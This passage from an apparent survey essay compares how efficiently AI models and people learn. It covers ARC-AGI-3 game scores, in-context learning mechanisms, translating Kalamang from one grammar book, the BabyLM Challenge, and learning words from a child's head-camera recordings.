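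The foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The first result shows that the model could handle that game's grids once people had supplied a strategy, but on the second game it might have failed either to see what mattered or to work out what to do. The foundation also studied 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and traced their failures to recurring mistakes in reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

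Memory explains part of the low scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which the official harness discarded after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold difference, while OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two figures probably come from different games. Still, even a threefold gain with the same model means that losing its earlier reasoning had held it back considerably. People keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the provider's context management allows a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other.

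### Fast learning or familiar training

The rise may mean that machines now learn new tasks efficiently, or that developers trained them on so many similar puzzles that they had little left to learn. Under Chollet's definition, that extra training would lower a model's measured intelligence, because it counts as experience, which is in the denominator.

The foundation believes that such training happened for the older puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, have a program check the answers, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles and leave few kinds of rule unfamiliar. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning translated numbers into the colours that ARC files use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good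 evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. Faisal also mentions a network with 76 million connections, tiny by current standards, that started from random settings and reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It had no broad training to draw on, so its skill must come mostly from training on puzzles.

Training of this kind explains the ARC-AGI-3 scores less completely. The 55 games are unpublished, and the foundation designed them to be unlike the public ones. It also checked whether any two games were too alike by testing whether one program could solve both while being much shorter than two separate programs. A model therefore has to discover most of a game's rules while playing it. But practice on other invented games could teach a model useful habits, such as trying each control once and noting what changed.

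Opus 5 offers a partial test, because Anthropic built it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its ARC-AGI-3 scores with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on another game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained the model on. The results also cover only one model, from July, and later models may have generalised better.

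Claire Stevenson and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer with letters instead of games. They gave children aged seven to nine, adults and four language models problems such as "if *ab* changes to *ac*, what should *gh* change to?" The answer is *gi*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Later problems used the same kinds of rule with the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of symbols. According to the University of Amsterdam, children got 67% of the symbol problems right, while the models sometimes fell below 20%. The university's headline figure for AI is 34%.

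The university names only ChatGPT among the four models and gives no version. Since the paper dates from 2025, all four are older than the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3. The study is good evidence that the language models of its time were poor at applying a familiar rule to unfamiliar symbols, a task a seven-year-old could do easily. We can't tell from it whether the models of late 2026 still have this weakness, but repeating the study with a newly invented alphabet would be inexpensive.

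The most likely account combines both explanations. The leading models learn the rules of new games in no more moves than people need, which the models of March 2026 could not do. But nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games the models were trained on first, so their efficiency by Chollet's full measure remains unknown.

### A random game in ten minutes

The survey's milestone of matching a novice at a random computer game within ten minutes allows training on other games, so it is less strict on this point than Chollet's definition. A model that had practised on thousands of puzzle games would still qualify.

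The time allowed is also close to that in the foundation's tests, where people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or ten minutes each. The leading models now play these games better than a novice. Astra usually needed fewer moves than the reference player, who is the median of the people who completed a level, excluding those who gave up.

The foundation's games are unrepresentative of computer games in general. They are small, wait for the player and always follow the same rules, while many other computer games are racing games, shooting games or long adventures in three dimensions. A model that thinks for a minute before each move would be too slow to steer a car in a racing game. Even on simple Atari action games, the general models in *AtariBench* mostly lost to specialised agents.

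Machines have therefore met the milestone for turn-based puzzle games, but no one has shown that they can meet it for games in general. Doing so would require a model that acts much faster as well as learning quickly. A direct test would use games chosen at random from those released after the model's training ended, give the model and a group of novices ten minutes with each, and count the model's processing time toward that limit.

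## Tasks and languages learned from a prompt

A language model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game does so without changing its connections. Everything it learns about the game comes from its input, or prompt. Learning from examples or instructions in a prompt is called in-context learning, and it became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable connection strengths, or weights. GPT-3's only training was to predict the next token in a large body of text. (A token is the unit a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than a word.)

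Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether GPT-3 could use an invented word after reading its definition. The prompt first defined a "whatpu" as a small furry animal and gave a sentence using the word. It then defined another invented word and left GPT-3 to write the sentence. After reading that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it produced the oddly spelled but recognisable past tense "screeghed". GPT-3 saw several examples of the task but only one definition of each word, so the test was few-shot for the task and one-shot for the word.

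Brown and colleagues also ran GPT-3 on dozens of standard tests with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100.

| Test | No examples | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Questions from web searches (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
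| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |

College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies. A score that rises with more examples doesn't show that the model learned a new skill. In LAMBADA, only the examples make clear that the answer must be a single word that ends the passage. In the knowledge tests, the examples don't contain the answers to later questions, so GPT-3 must have learned those answers during training.

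Unscrambling words is better evidence of learning. With 100 examples, GPT-3 solved 38.6% of words whose letters had been moved round in a cycle and 15.1% of anagrams that kept only the first and last letters in place, but it never learned to reverse the letters of a word. With one example, its accuracy on the first two tasks fell by half or more, and with none it could rarely do any of the three. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 does seem to learn such tasks from the prompt, since these puzzles are unlikely to be common in ordinary text, though they couldn't confirm that the puzzles were rare.

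GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which limited the number of examples a prompt could hold. *Structured Prompting* (2022) raised the number to about 1,000. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that performance kept improving beyond 2,000 examples, and sometimes exceeded that of pretrained models whose weights had been changed by further training (fine-tuning) on thousands of examples from the same collection. Performance hardly fell when each example could draw only on nearby parts of the prompt and only the test question could use all the examples. This suggests that the model gains mainly by finding relevant examples, and less by combining them all into a general rule.

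By 2025, some models could accept prompts of a million tokens. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) put a grammar of more than 300,000 tokens into one prompt. Users can now supply a whole manual or have a search program select the most relevant passages.

### How a model can learn without changing its weights

Researchers have proposed several explanations of in-context learning. One involves attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in different ways. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a prompt contains "Gigamuru" and the model has just written "Giga", an induction head can supply "muru". A head in an earlier layer first marks each token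 with the one before it, and the induction head then finds "muru" because it is marked with "Giga".

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as models suddenly get better at using earlier text. When they removed these heads from small models, much of that ability disappeared. Their evidence for large models was weaker, mainly that the two changes happened at the same time. Heads that only copy exactly can't explain how a model solves an anagram it hasn't seen, but heads that match similar meanings instead of identical tokens could do more.

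Another explanation treats in-context learning as inference about which task the prompt poses. Pretraining text contains many kinds of document, so a model that predicts text well has to infer which kind it is reading. In a simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose a model can already do many tasks, and the odds are initially 100 to 1 against the right one. If each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under that task as under the alternatives, two examples make the odds even, and four make them 100 to 1 in favour. A few examples are enough because the model only has to identify the task, not learn it from scratch.

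*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used GPT-3 to test this account's prediction that longer examples should help even when their number stays the same, because the extra text gives more clues about the task. On LAMBADA, switching from five short examples to five long ones gave about 56% of the improvement gained by switching to ten short ones. Repeating the short examples to make the prompt equally long did not help. But the improvement from longer examples was only about one percentage point, and other accounts might also predict it.

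On a third view, the network runs a learning algorithm as it reads. Suppose a prompt contains number pairs (x_i, y_i), and the task is to predict y for a new x. A simple learner could start with a weight w of zero and take one step to reduce its squared error, which gives w = η Σ x_i y_i, where η is the step size. Its prediction is then:

w·x = η Σ y_i (x_i·x)

The right-hand side is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new input. An attention head can calculate this kind of sum directly. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for x = 3 is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, which continues the pattern of doubling. The network has in effect taken a training step, but the weight w exists only in its calculations.

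Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks trained on problems like this behave much as if they were taking such steps. Shivam Garg and colleagues found that networks could learn new linear functions from a prompt about as well as a standard statistical method. Both groups trained networks specifically for such problems, so their results show what the architecture can do, but not how much language models rely on that ability.

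Whether a network learns from its prompt also depends on its training data. Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on sequences of labelled Omniglot characters. The networks learned to use labels given in the prompt when the training data included many rare characters and were "bursty", meaning that the same character recurred several times within a sequence. When characters were spread evenly across sequences, the networks tended to store the labels in their weights. A moderately skewed mixture, with a few common characters and many rare ones, produced networks that could both use labels from the prompt and recall labels stored in their weights. Ordinary text has this mixture too. A surname, for example, may be absent from most documents but appear repeatedly in one.

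These explanations are compatible, since induction heads could be part of how a network infers a task or runs a learning algorithm. But they have different implications for sample efficiency. If the examples only identify a familiar task, nearly all the learning happened during pretraining. Translating a language absent from the pretraining text is a useful test, because the model may already know how to translate but has to learn the words from the prompt.

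### Kalamang from one book

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built such a test, Machine Translation from One Book, around Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The grammar is about 500 pages long and contains more than a thousand translated examples of its own.

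The test scores translations with chrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. A correct translation that uses different words therefore loses points. Shaw and colleagues give the following scores for translation from English into Kalamang, including their own results with GPT-4.1.

| Translator | Materials | chrF |
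|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 17.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar | 44.7 |
| Best model in the original test | Selected materials | 45.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sentence pairs | 56.7 |
| Human linguist | Grammar and other materials | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Grammar and sentence pairs | 58.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole grammar and other materials | 59.1 |

Gemini's two-point lead over the linguist is too small to mean much, since the GPT-4.1 scores with sentence pairs have a standard deviation of about three points. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) also points out that each direction had only 50 short, easy test sentences, and that the linguist could have learned from them while translating. The model and the linguist therefore seem to have been about equally good.

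Aycock and colleagues then asked which part of the book the model had learned from. They separated the translated examples from the grammatical explanations and gave each to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. The scores below use chrF++, which also counts matching words, so they aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Materials in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
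|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples per word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book, word list and extra sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations made up most of the book but helped the model less than a word list did. For translation into Kalamang, however, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because scores rose in line with the share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the prompt. Using a search program to pick out similar sentences worked better still, with less than a hundredth of the text.

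*Back to School* (2024) extended the comparison to 16 languages. In all but three cases, according to Shaw and colleagues, the model did better with just a dictionary and sentence pairs than with the full grammar added. Grammatical information can still help models, however. When Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it did best with translated examples plus a summary of features such as word order.

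### Translation results from 2025 and 2026

Shaw and colleagues made a more demanding comparison with a person, using Kanuri, a language with nearly ten million speakers but little digital text. They digitised a printed grammar, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to have been trained on it. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 English sentences using the grammar and a dictionary. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences twice, once with the dictionary and the whole grammar, and once with the dictionary and only the grammar's translated examples.

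Native speakers compared the fluency of the results with that of a native speaker's translation. To measure accuracy, other native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. On both measures, 100% would mean that judges preferred the translation as often as the native speaker's.

| Translator | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
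| GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 17.7 | 8.7% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1, translated examples | 19.2 | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| Linguist | 19.3 | 11.5% | 26.9% |

The model and the linguist were again about equal, but both were far worse than a native speaker. The sentences were longer and more complicated than those in the Kalamang test, which shows how much the apparent quality of such translations depends on the sentences chosen.

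Models might fail to use grammars because nobody has trained them to. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to use reference materials for other languages. The model wrote several translations of each sentence, and training made those with above-average chrF scores more likely. This rewarded the model for using the materials well without showing it the correct translation. Like meta-learning for images, the training was meant to teach a way of learning that carries over to new cases.

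The training also helped with languages outside the training set. On five of them, one model's average score rose from 18 points to 27. Its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6, still far below those of the large models. But even after practice with grammars, the model made little use of them. When Šnajdr and colleagues removed the grammar passages from both training and testing, the Kalamang score fell by only 1.5 points. Removing the sentence pairs lowered it by 7.3 points, and removing the dictionary lowered it by 8.4.

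Knowing other languages also helps. *ConlangBench* (2026) tested models on constructed languages and found that the models translated better when the vocabulary came from natural languages. The difference remained after subtracting the score for copying the English sentence. A language related to one the model knows is therefore an easier test of learning than an isolated one.

### Whether the translation milestone has been met

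The survey's task provides only one bilingual document, whereas the Kalamang test provides more material, including a dictionary. But translated sentences were the most useful part of the Kalamang material, and a bilingual document consists of these. The survey's document also contains every word of the new text, which helps considerably, since the Kalamang scores closely followed vocabulary coverage.

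The milestone is probably feasible by the survey's standard. Models from 2024 and 2025 already matched individual linguists on two languages, and those available in late 2026 are much more capable. They still need to be compared, on a difficult language, with a team of experts who can check each other's work and study the document for weeks. A convincing test would need newly collected material, because Visser's grammar has been freely available since 2022. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the Kalamang test, omits sample questions to keep them from leaking into future training data.

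### People and models learning the same facts

A translator can keep consulting an open grammar book, but the models in Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025) had to remember what they learned. The paper compared them with people on an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. People and models learned the ranking from true-or-false statements about neighbours in it, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein." Each pair of names always appeared in the same order.

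The test then included reversed statements, such as whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln, and statements about people further apart in the ranking. If Lincoln ranks above Einstein and Einstein ranks above Kennedy, a learner should be able to infer that Lincoln ranks above Kennedy. In half the rankings, Einstein was above Elvis Presley, as most people would expect, and in the other half he was below Presley.

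Seventy-two people went through the eight learning statements 20 times, with feedback. Han and McClelland fine-tuned three open models of about 70 billion weights on the same statements. In another condition, they left the weights unchanged and kept all the statements and answers in the prompt.

| Learner | Repetitions to exceed 90% on the learned statements | Test accuracy, expected order | Test accuracy, unexpected order |
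|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 78.5% | 72.8% |
| Models using the prompt | 2 or fewer | Below people | Below people |

Fine-tuned models perfectly answered the statements they had trained on but did no better than chance on reversed ones. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had already found this weakness in 2023 and named it the reversal curse. Models using the prompt did better overall, but they still made more mistakes on inferences across several places in the ranking when its order was unexpected.

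More than half the successful participants said they had turned the statements into a single ranked list while learning. During the test, participants who used such a list were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others and answered faster. One of the models hadn't made such a list itself, but it answered every test question correctly when Han and McClelland put one in the prompt.

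This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning stores facts less flexibly than people do. The difference in speed is less certain, because it depends on the training settings, and Han and McClelland tried only a few. They also excluded the 18 people who failed to learn the statements, which raised the human test scores. The models date from 2024, and a newer model trained to reason at length might well write out the ranking without being asked.

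Other comparisons of fine-tuning with prompting give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Fine-tuning did well in translation when the test resembled the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations, Šnajdr and colleagues' model scored 60 on varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, that it had trained on, compared with 52 after their reward-based training. But fine-tuning made the model worse at using materials about unfamiliar languages. It averaged 9 on the five tested, half its score before any training.

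### Keeping what a prompt has taught

As a model reads a prompt, it computes lists of numbers for each token and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens. Everything the model has learned from the prompt is stored in these numbers. The system discards them when the context ends and the weights stay the same, so a model that has just translated Kalamang competently starts the next conversation no better at the language than it was before it read the prompt.

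The simplest remedy is to save the text, or notes about it, and put it back into the next prompt. The model has to process it again each time, and it takes up space that other material could use. *Cartridges* instead converts a long document in advance into a compact set of internal numbers, which the system can load when needed. The model's weights stay the same, so it still has to load these numbers to use the document. *SIEVE* aims to put the content of a prompt into the weights, so that the model no longer needs the prompt.

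A model can learn a narrow task from one book and retain it. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on the grammar's translated examples for about an hour on one graphics chip. With no book in the prompt, the model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini Flash with the whole book. It did less well translating into English, scoring 28.6 against Gemini's 34.4. Fine-tuning Gemini on the examples worked worse than putting them in its prompt.

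Without any reference materials, Šnajdr and colleagues' fine-tuned model still scored 46 on the Romansh varieties it had studied, compared with 30 for the model trained by rewards. Fine-tuning had therefore stored more of the language in the weights, but it had also left the model very poor at using materials for unfamiliar languages.

Having a model reason about new material before training on it can make its stored knowledge more flexible. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuned models generalised better when the training data included inferences a model had drawn after being given the material in a prompt. Han and McClelland's best participants did something similar when they turned separate statements into a ranking, but the researchers had to arrange this step for the model.

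## A first language from as many words as a child hears

A model can learn to translate Kalamang from one book because it has already learned English and other languages from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A child learning a first language has no earlier language to draw on. To compare the two, we have to count all the words each has learned from.

### Counting the words

The American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attempts this count in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026. He assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to nearly 12 million words a year and 210 million by age 18, which he gives as about 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

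Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many. A million-fold difference would require 200 trillion, so Patel's phrase fits only the top of his range. Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell where in that range their models fall.

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, had earlier estimated the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 times. Complete records of what children hear are hard to collect, so Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, extrapolated from samples of speech. His low estimate, for children who hear little speech, is about 100,000 words a month, and his high estimate is about a million. The table below divides three amounts of training data by his totals.

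| Learner | Words | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million | 170,000 times | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million | 17,000 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 20-year-old, high estimate, speech only | 200 million | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 20-year-old, high estimate, speech and reading | 400 million | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

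Frank was writing about models like Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on about a trillion tokens in 2022. Patel's ratio is larger mainly because developers now use more data. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words, so this figure also fits a model of Chinchilla's generation better than one from 2026.

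All of these ratios compare learners at different levels of skill. A five-year-old speaks fluently but can't write software or summarise a contract, and much of a model's training data helps it do things like these. As with AlphaGo's games, the ratios show how much data developers used, not how much a machine needs to learn a language. To measure that, researchers have to train machines on only as many words as a child hears and test how much language they learn.

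### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, entrants train language models on about as many words as a child hears. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set two main limits on training data: 100 million words for the "Strict" track and 10 million for "Strict-Small". The larger limit is close to the number of words a child hears by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, and the smaller falls within Frank's range for a five-year-old.

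Only part of the standard training text is like what a child would hear. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of it was developmentally plausible in its first year. The 2025 version has about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from adult conversations. The words also come as text, so the models never have to pick them out of a stream of sound.

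Since 2025 the organisers have limited repetition too, usually to ten passes through the text. In 2024 they had found that more passes gave better scores, which favoured teams with more computers. They also thought it implausible that a child would hear every sentence hundreds of times.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model that predicts one word at a time gives a sentence this probability:

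P(w_1, …, w_n) = ∏ P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. EWoK, a test of world knowledge, works similarly. In a third test, the model reads about someone putting objects into boxes and taking them out, and must give the correct contents a higher probability than four other options. For other tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, the researchers first fine-tune the model.

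In 2025 the organisers added measures of how closely a model resembles people. One uses surprisal, −log P(word), which is high when the model gives a word a low probability. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so the test checks whether the model's surprisal rises where people slow down. Another compares the past tenses that models and people favour for invented verbs, such as "veeded" or "ved" for "veed".

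### Winning methods and scores

The 2023 competition drew more than 30 entries. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won both text-only tracks with a network that learned how much each layer should use the output of every earlier layer. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, explain that the rules changed in 2024 to let entrants assemble their own training text within the word limits. Charpentier and Samuel won again with GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next token, as GPT-3 does, and by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into many exercises, which probably helps when text is scarce.

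The tests changed from year to year, so scores from different years aren't comparable. But the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the 2025 rules as a baseline, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports its scores beside those of the new entries. For each measure below, GPT-BERT's figure is the best score among several versions of the model.

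| Track | System | Language tasks | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple Diffusion (won on language tasks) | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| Strict | CLASS-IT (won on similarity) | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| Strict | GPT-BERT (baseline) | 63.0 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay (won on language tasks) | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| Strict-Small | MoEP (won on similarity) | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-BERT (baseline) | 57.3 | 18.9 |

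Simple Diffusion learns to restore text with missing words. CLASS-IT adds training on instructions and answers. AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the words that the network predicts least accurately, and MoEP divides the network into specialised modules.

Progress with a fixed number of words has been slow since 2024, at least on these tests. Neither winner in the Strict track matched the previous year's winner, and the Strict-Small winner beat it by only one point on language tasks. GPT-BERT scored about six points higher when trained on ten times as many words, although the organisers also made its network four times as large.

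MoEP's high similarity score may be unreliable. The model did especially well on a test that compares the order in which models and children learn words. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that this test used only one to five words for the models in that study. If MoEP was also tested on so few words, its score means little.

In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) added a track in which entrants divide 100 million tokens among English, Dutch and Chinese. They also released a cleaned version of the standard text, after other researchers had found more hateful material in it than in the data used to train some larger models. No official ranking for 2026 appears to be available yet. One entrant claims, in a description hosted by FriendliAI, that its multilingual model has an average score of about 45 to 47, against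 38.9 for the best baseline.

Eighteen teams reached the final stage of a separate Chinese competition, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), and the best score for language understanding was 60.99. The winners of all three tracks used networks that read the text on both sides of a word, which suggests that the benefit of this kind of training on small amounts of text isn't limited to English.

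### What models learn from 100 million words

These models learn grammar better than they learn anything else. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 entries were comparable on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on far more text. Most of that extra text is therefore unnecessary for learning the kind of grammar BLiMP tests.

Grammar that links distant words is harder to learn. In "What did Anna say that Ben bought?", "what" is the object of "bought", six words later. Models trained on 10 or 100 million words partly learn such links, but they often fail to extend them to new constructions. They also don't fully learn where English forbids these links, as in "What did Anna meet the man who bought?"

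The models start to improve on past tenses for invented verbs only after much other training. Charpentier and colleagues saw no improvement during the first 10 to 50 million words, counting repeats, and then a fairly steady rise. They suggest that the models may move from memorising forms to learning a general rule, but they haven't tested this explanation.

The models' world knowledge is much weaker, and their scores on EWoK are only slightly better than guessing. They are also poor at recognising when a speaker breaks the expectations of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Abstracts in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* report that models trained on up to 100 million words recognise these breaches better than those trained on 10 million, but worse than children do.

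The largest gap is in learning from a prompt. The organisers considered giving models their instructions in prompts, but found that models trained on this little data couldn't use them reliably. They cite Olsson's work on induction heads, the parts of a network that help it reuse earlier text, which appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least six times the number of words a well-read 20-year-old has encountered. Frank points out that a child with far less input can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Large language models adapt efficiently because they can learn from a prompt, but with current methods this ability seems to need more language than a person ever receives.

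Frank put the contrast more bluntly in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, an August 2026 article in *MIT Technology Review* (Wilkins, 2026). He said that toddlers start producing sentences after roughly 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would be a "nonsense generator" after 30 million. This fairly describes the text that such a model would write, but it understates how much grammar models trained with better methods can learn from the same number of words.

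### Learning words from one child's recordings

Models that learn only from text have no exposure to the things that words refer to. To address this, Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake used 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, *Science*, 2024). If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, the recordings cover less than 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

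The researchers paired still frames with the words someone was saying at the time and trained a network in the same way as CLIP, to bring each frame's embedding close to that of its own words. For each matching pair, training reduces the following loss:

loss = −log [exp(s) / Σ exp(s_j)]

Here s is the similarity between the frame and its own utterance, and the sum covers the frame's similarities to all the utterances in the batch, including its own. If s is 2 and three other utterances have similarities of 0, the matching utterance gets a share of about 71% and the loss is about 0.34. The part of the model that processes images had been pretrained only on video from the same child.

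In the main test, the network had to pick which of four frames matched a word such as "ball". It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and about 67% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The network was much less accurate on photographs of objects from outside the child's recordings, though still better than chance.

The result shows that a general learning method can connect some common nouns with objects using a small part of one child's experience. It doesn't show that children learn this way. The test also didn't cover grammar, and its frames came from the same surroundings as the training data.

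Later work uses more video. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to include more than 500 hours of recordings from three children. Networks trained separately on each child's recordings all learned links between words and objects, so the first result wasn't specific to one child. Bria Long and colleagues collected BabyView, whose first release had nearly 500 hours of video. Models trained on it improved with more video but remained worse than models trained on collections that people had selected and organised.

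One reason may be that everyday speech often doesn't describe what a child is looking at. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) measured how often the words in such recordings match what the child can see. Clear matches, such as someone saying "look at the ball" while a ball is in view, were rare compared with those in standard collections of captioned pictures.

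### Whether a child's advantages also help models

Frank offers three possible explanations for children's efficiency. Infants may start with useful knowledge or constraints from evolution, which a later section covers. They also learn through several senses, and much of the language they hear comes from exchanges they take part in. Frank adds that part of the apparent gap may come from testing children on simple tasks with plenty of support and models on harder ones, but he expects a large gap to remain.

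Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute and colleagues in Britain give a similar account in a framework published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* summarises their view that children learn faster because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. Children explore, respond to other people and combine what they see, hear and touch, and these abilities change as they grow. The framework brings together existing evidence about children. Experiments with models have had mixed results on whether learning in these ways would make a machine more efficient.

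*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that, when text was very scarce, models trained with pictures learned some aspects of word meaning from less data than text-only models. With more text, the text-only models caught up or did better, and the learning methods had difficulty combining information from pictures and sentences. In BabyLM's image track, no entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025. One 2025 workshop paper did report beating them by letting the network adjust, word by word, how much it relied on the picture. It also argued that the organisers' image embeddings might be limiting entrants' results.

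Blind children provide evidence that sight isn't essential for grammar. Their syntax develops on the same timeline as sighted children's, according to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), although they know fewer words for things that can be seen but not touched, such as the moon. They still have touch, hearing and conversation, so the evidence doesn't rule out a benefit from the senses in general.

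Patel estimates that counting sensory experience would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If so, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have had 100 to 1,000 times as much data as a person, rather than 50,000 times. But there is no agreed way to convert sights and sounds into tokens. Patel also doubts that this extra data explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as others.

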